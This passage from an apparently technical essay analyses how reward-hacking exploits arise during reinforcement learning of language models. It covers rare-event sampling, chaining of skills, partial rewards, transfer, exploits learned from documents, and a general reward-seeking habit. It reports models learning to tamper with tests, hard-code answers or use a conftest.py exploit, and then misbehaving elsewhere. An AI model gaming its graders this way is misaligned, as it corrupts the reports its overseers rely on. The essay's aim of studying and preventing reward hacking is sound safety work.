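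Measurements of coverage also depend on the prompt. Lin and colleagues found that RL seems to widen coverage much more when researchers test the starting model with a template that suppresses its reasoning. With that template, the starting model answered 48% of 50 hard problems correctly at least once, but a judge accepted its reasoning on only 16%. So a developer who wants to know how likely the starting model is to use an exploit has to measure this with the prompts that RL will use.

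### A task that went from 0% to 100%

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, report a case in which RL did much more. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 game about factories that sort robots by their coloured tape, into a small programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

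Plain GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of tests a program passed. This helped at first, but the gains levelled off after about 100 steps, and almost no program passed every test. After this warm-up, they switched to the all-or-nothing reward, which fewer than 1% of programs earned for about 450 steps. The success rate then rose sharply, and the trained model solved all 100 test puzzles.

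### What zero successes can show

A model that scores 0% at 128 attempts may still have a small chance of success. With 95% confidence, 128 failures on a single puzzle put the probability of success below about 3/128, or 2.3%. If all 100 puzzles were equally hard, the 12,800 failures together would lower this limit to 0.023%. Sun and colleagues sampled 768 programs per training step by default, so at that rate a correct program would appear about once every six steps. Since plain GRPO stalled, the true rate was probably lower, or the successes were too rare to have much effect.

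Larger samples can reverse the conclusion that a starting model is unable to solve a problem. On a set of dice problems, Wu and colleagues found that a starting model solved none when given four attempts at each, but all of them when given 8,192. They caution that with so many attempts, even occasional errors by the checker can make a problem look solved.

Sampling the untrained model too few times can also make RL seem to have added abilities that the model already had. *KARL* (2026) reports that its trained search agent's best score in two attempts beat the untrained model's best in sixteen, and takes this as evidence of new ability. But sixteen attempts are too few to show that the ability is new, because the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match their RL-trained versions.

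Part of the dispute is about words, because a softmax gives every possible output some probability, so in the strictest sense RL never creates a new one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually form a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts. For reward hacking, the practical question is whether an exploit is likely enough to appear during training. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs produced over 19.3 million answers, or about 59,000 per run. An exploit with a fixed probability of one in a million per answer would appear in about 6% of such runs, and about 19 times across all 325.

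An exploit that the starting policy already samples is like genetic variation already present in a population, while one that becomes likely only through training is more like a new mutation. However, mutations arise whether or not they are useful, whereas the updates that make a new exploit likely enough to sample usually come from rewards for related behavior.

### Combining steps the model already knows

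Many exploits take several steps. To tamper with a test, a model may have to find the test file, identify the check, rewrite it and leave code that still runs. If the steps succeed independently, the probability of the whole exploit is the product of their probabilities.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that RL can seem to create abilities by making the individual steps of a task more reliable. If each of five steps succeeds 30% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 0.24% of the time, and 128 attempts would usually all fail. If each step improves to 70%, the chain succeeds 17% of the time. They trained models with GRPO on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains closely followed the product of the step probabilities, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

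Honest training could make an exploit more likely in the same way. Suppose an exploit needs five steps that are also useful for real work, and the policy completes each one 10% of the time. The exploit then appears in one answer in 100,000. If training raises each step's success rate to 40%, the exploit appears in about one answer in 100, even though the grader has never rewarded it.

This assumes that the model tries to chain the steps, which it may not do. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small models on two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test problems that required both, with 64 attempts at each. Qu then trained them with GRPO, rewarding only complete solutions. Two models stayed at zero, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached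 an average of 48%.

The likely reason, Qu found, is that before RL Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That could have been as few as 6 successes in 128,000 attempts, and none of its 9,600 attempts at the test problems had succeeded. When fine-tuning had taught the models only one of the two operations, RL did not help any of them.

Other studies disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended chains from two parts to as many as five when fine-tuning had included two-part examples, but brought no improvement when it hadn't. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that RL on separate skills did not reliably help with combined tasks. But *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that RL produced new combinations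 once fine-tuning had taught each skill separately. The results may differ because some of these models occasionally produced a full combination by chance and others never did, as in Qu's experiment.

### Rewards for partial progress

The Manufactoria experiment suggests that RL can also find an exploit without the policy first sampling it in full, if the grader rewards incomplete versions. For example, if a grader gives reward for each test passed, a program that hard-codes the answer to one test gets a little reward, one that hard-codes two gets more, and RL can reinforce each improvement. The bacteria that evolved to feed on citrate probably also needed earlier mutations, but natural selection would not have favoured those mutations for making citrate use possible later.

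Sun and colleagues studied honest solutions, so applying their result to exploits is an extrapolation. Partial rewards don't always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of tests passed rose modestly and then levelled off, while the share of complete solutions stayed at zero.

### Transfer from other prompts

An exploit can also become common on a prompt where the policy has never sampled it, because rewards on other prompts change the same parameters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses an idealized case in which RL keeps only certain strategies and preserves their relative probabilities. Success on a new prompt is then

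(starting probability of kept strategies that work there) / (starting probability of all kept strategies)

Suppose that on a new prompt the starting policy tampers with the test 0.1% of the time and uses one of the strategies that RL kept, including tampering, 1% of the time. If tampering is the only kept strategy that works there, the success rate after RL is 0.1% / 1% = 10%. If none of the kept strategies works, the success rate falls to zero, even if the starting policy had another way to solve the problem. RL can therefore raise or lower coverage on a new prompt.

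How well a skill transfers seems to depend on how similar the tasks are. Sun and colleagues tried two training sequences that both began with basic Manufactoria puzzles and ended with the colour-sequence puzzles. In between, one sequence used puzzles about matching colour patterns, and the other used puzzles that treat colours as binary digits and compare numbers. These two families were about equally difficult, but only the pattern puzzles led to near-complete mastery of the final family.

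In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls. Training on single features, such as gravity or a moving box, raised success on some unseen combinations from almost zero to 60–70%. But success stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of insight, such as recognizing starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly. We might therefore expect an exploit to spread easily between environments that share a test program, and less easily to environments with a different kind of grader.

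### Exploits described in prompts and documents

A model can also learn of an exploit by reading about it. In an experiment published in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models knowledge of several exploits before RL, either in the prompt or through training on documents that described them. The models learned to use the exploits during RL on coding tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated tests, as described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026).

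Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. In one version, the prompt described three exploits and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway at most strengths of the KL penalty.

In the other version, the researchers created roughly 70,000 synthetic documents, including fake news articles, research papers and blog posts. One blog post described an exploit that uses conftest.py, a configuration file for a Python testing tool. The models learned about the exploits from these documents, but before RL they were mostly no more likely to use the exploits unless the prompt mildly encouraged it. Although the RL prompts did not mention the exploits, both Olmo models learned to use them in both of their runs, while neither GPT-OSS model did. When the researchers combined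 the documents with the prompt descriptions, all four models learned to hack.

A low rate of hacking before RL therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge to hack. The contrast between the model families could mean that extensive post-training protects a model. GPT-OSS had already been through OpenAI's post-training, while the Olmo models had received only a short round of instruction tuning. But the families differ in many other ways. The comparison runs also disabled the exploits, so they can't show whether the Olmo models would have found the exploits without the documents.

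Misbehaviour in unrelated tests was less consistent than the hacking. One Olmo run that had learned from documents misbehaved in 65% of cases on a test about framing a colleague, but rates were mostly much lower in the other runs and tests.

Golechha and colleagues note that documents about reward hacking could easily enter pretraining data, and may have done so already. In biological terms, such documents resemble migration more than mutation, because they bring in exploits that arose elsewhere. Preference tuning may do little to stop this, since it can suppress a behaviour without erasing the knowledge behind it.

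### A general habit of seeking reward

The routes described so far lead to particular exploits. A model could also learn a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, then use that habit to find exploits on prompts where it has never cheated.

Some AI safety researchers analyse such habits using the behavioral selection model. It treats a model's behaviour as the product of many internal patterns, which gain or lose influence according to the behaviour they cause. Suppose one pattern steers the model towards writing correct code and another towards passing the tests. Where both lead to the same code, RL rewards them equally, and the starting model helps determine which one prevails. Where the tests are flawed, RL favours the pattern that steers the model towards passing them.

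Whether a model looks for exploits can make a large difference, as it did for EleutherAI's Qwen model, but models can also cheat without reasoning about the grader.

A simple calculation suggests when a reward-seeking habit would take over. Suppose a policy trains in N environments. In each one it either seeks reward, with probability p, or relies on a skill specific to that environment. Reward-seeking succeeds 90% of the time everywhere. Each local skill succeeds a fraction s of the time, starting at 10%, and improves with practice. Whatever the policy learns about whether to seek reward applies in every environment, but local skills do not transfer. Under the plain softmax gradient, the log-odds of the two grow at these rates:

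- Reward-seeking: N × p(1 − p) × (0.9 − s)
- Local skill: (1 − p) × s(1 − s)

The habit gains only while s is below 0.9, so it has to become common before the local skills catch up. More environments speed up the habit but not the local skills. If p starts small, the habit becomes common in time when N exceeds roughly 0.1/p.

| Starting share of reward-seeking | Environments needed for it to win |
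|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 |
| 0.1% | about 100 |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 |

The rarer the habit is at the start, the more environments are needed before training favors it over local skills. Making the habit ten times rarer protects the policy only until the developer uses about ten times as many environments. These numbers depend on the calculation's assumptions. If only half of each update to the habit carried over to other environments, the number needed would roughly double. If local skills transferred as well as the habit does, adding environments would no longer help the habit. Researchers would have to measure these quantities in real models before using the calculation to predict a training run.

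### How long removing an exploit protects a run

A run of 1,000 steps with 256 answers each samples 256,000 answers. If an exploit's probability stayed constant throughout the run, it would have to be below about one in five million for there to be a 95% chance that the exploit never appears. To confirm by sampling that the probability is this low, a developer would need about 15 million answers without an instance of the exploit, nearly 60 times as many as the run itself samples.

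A few appearances may not be enough for an exploit to take over. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the exploits that took over had been rewarded at least 234 times before onset. Wang and colleagues' models did not learn to exploit two judge biases, one toward polite closings in instruction-following tasks and one toward rigid formats in answers to medical questions. The researchers expect that this would have taken much longer training. But no fixed level of rarity is safe, since Gemma learned to combine two operations within 150 updates even though it very rarely succeeded at first.

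An exploit can also become more likely during training without being rewarded. Removing it from the starting policy should therefore protect for longest when the exploit requires a step that the model can't perform and that other tasks don't teach. Protection is likely to be weaker when the exploit combines ordinary skills, such as editing files and running tests, because RL improves those skills through legitimate tasks. The risk is greater when many environments share a flaw, since an exploit found in one can spread to the rest.

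Developers can compensate by searching for the exploit throughout the run, but only if they know what it looks like. An exploit that has reached 0.1% of answers will usually turn up within a dozen steps. If GRPO uses small groups, the exploit will still be far from appearing in most answers by then, so developers may have time to repair the grader.
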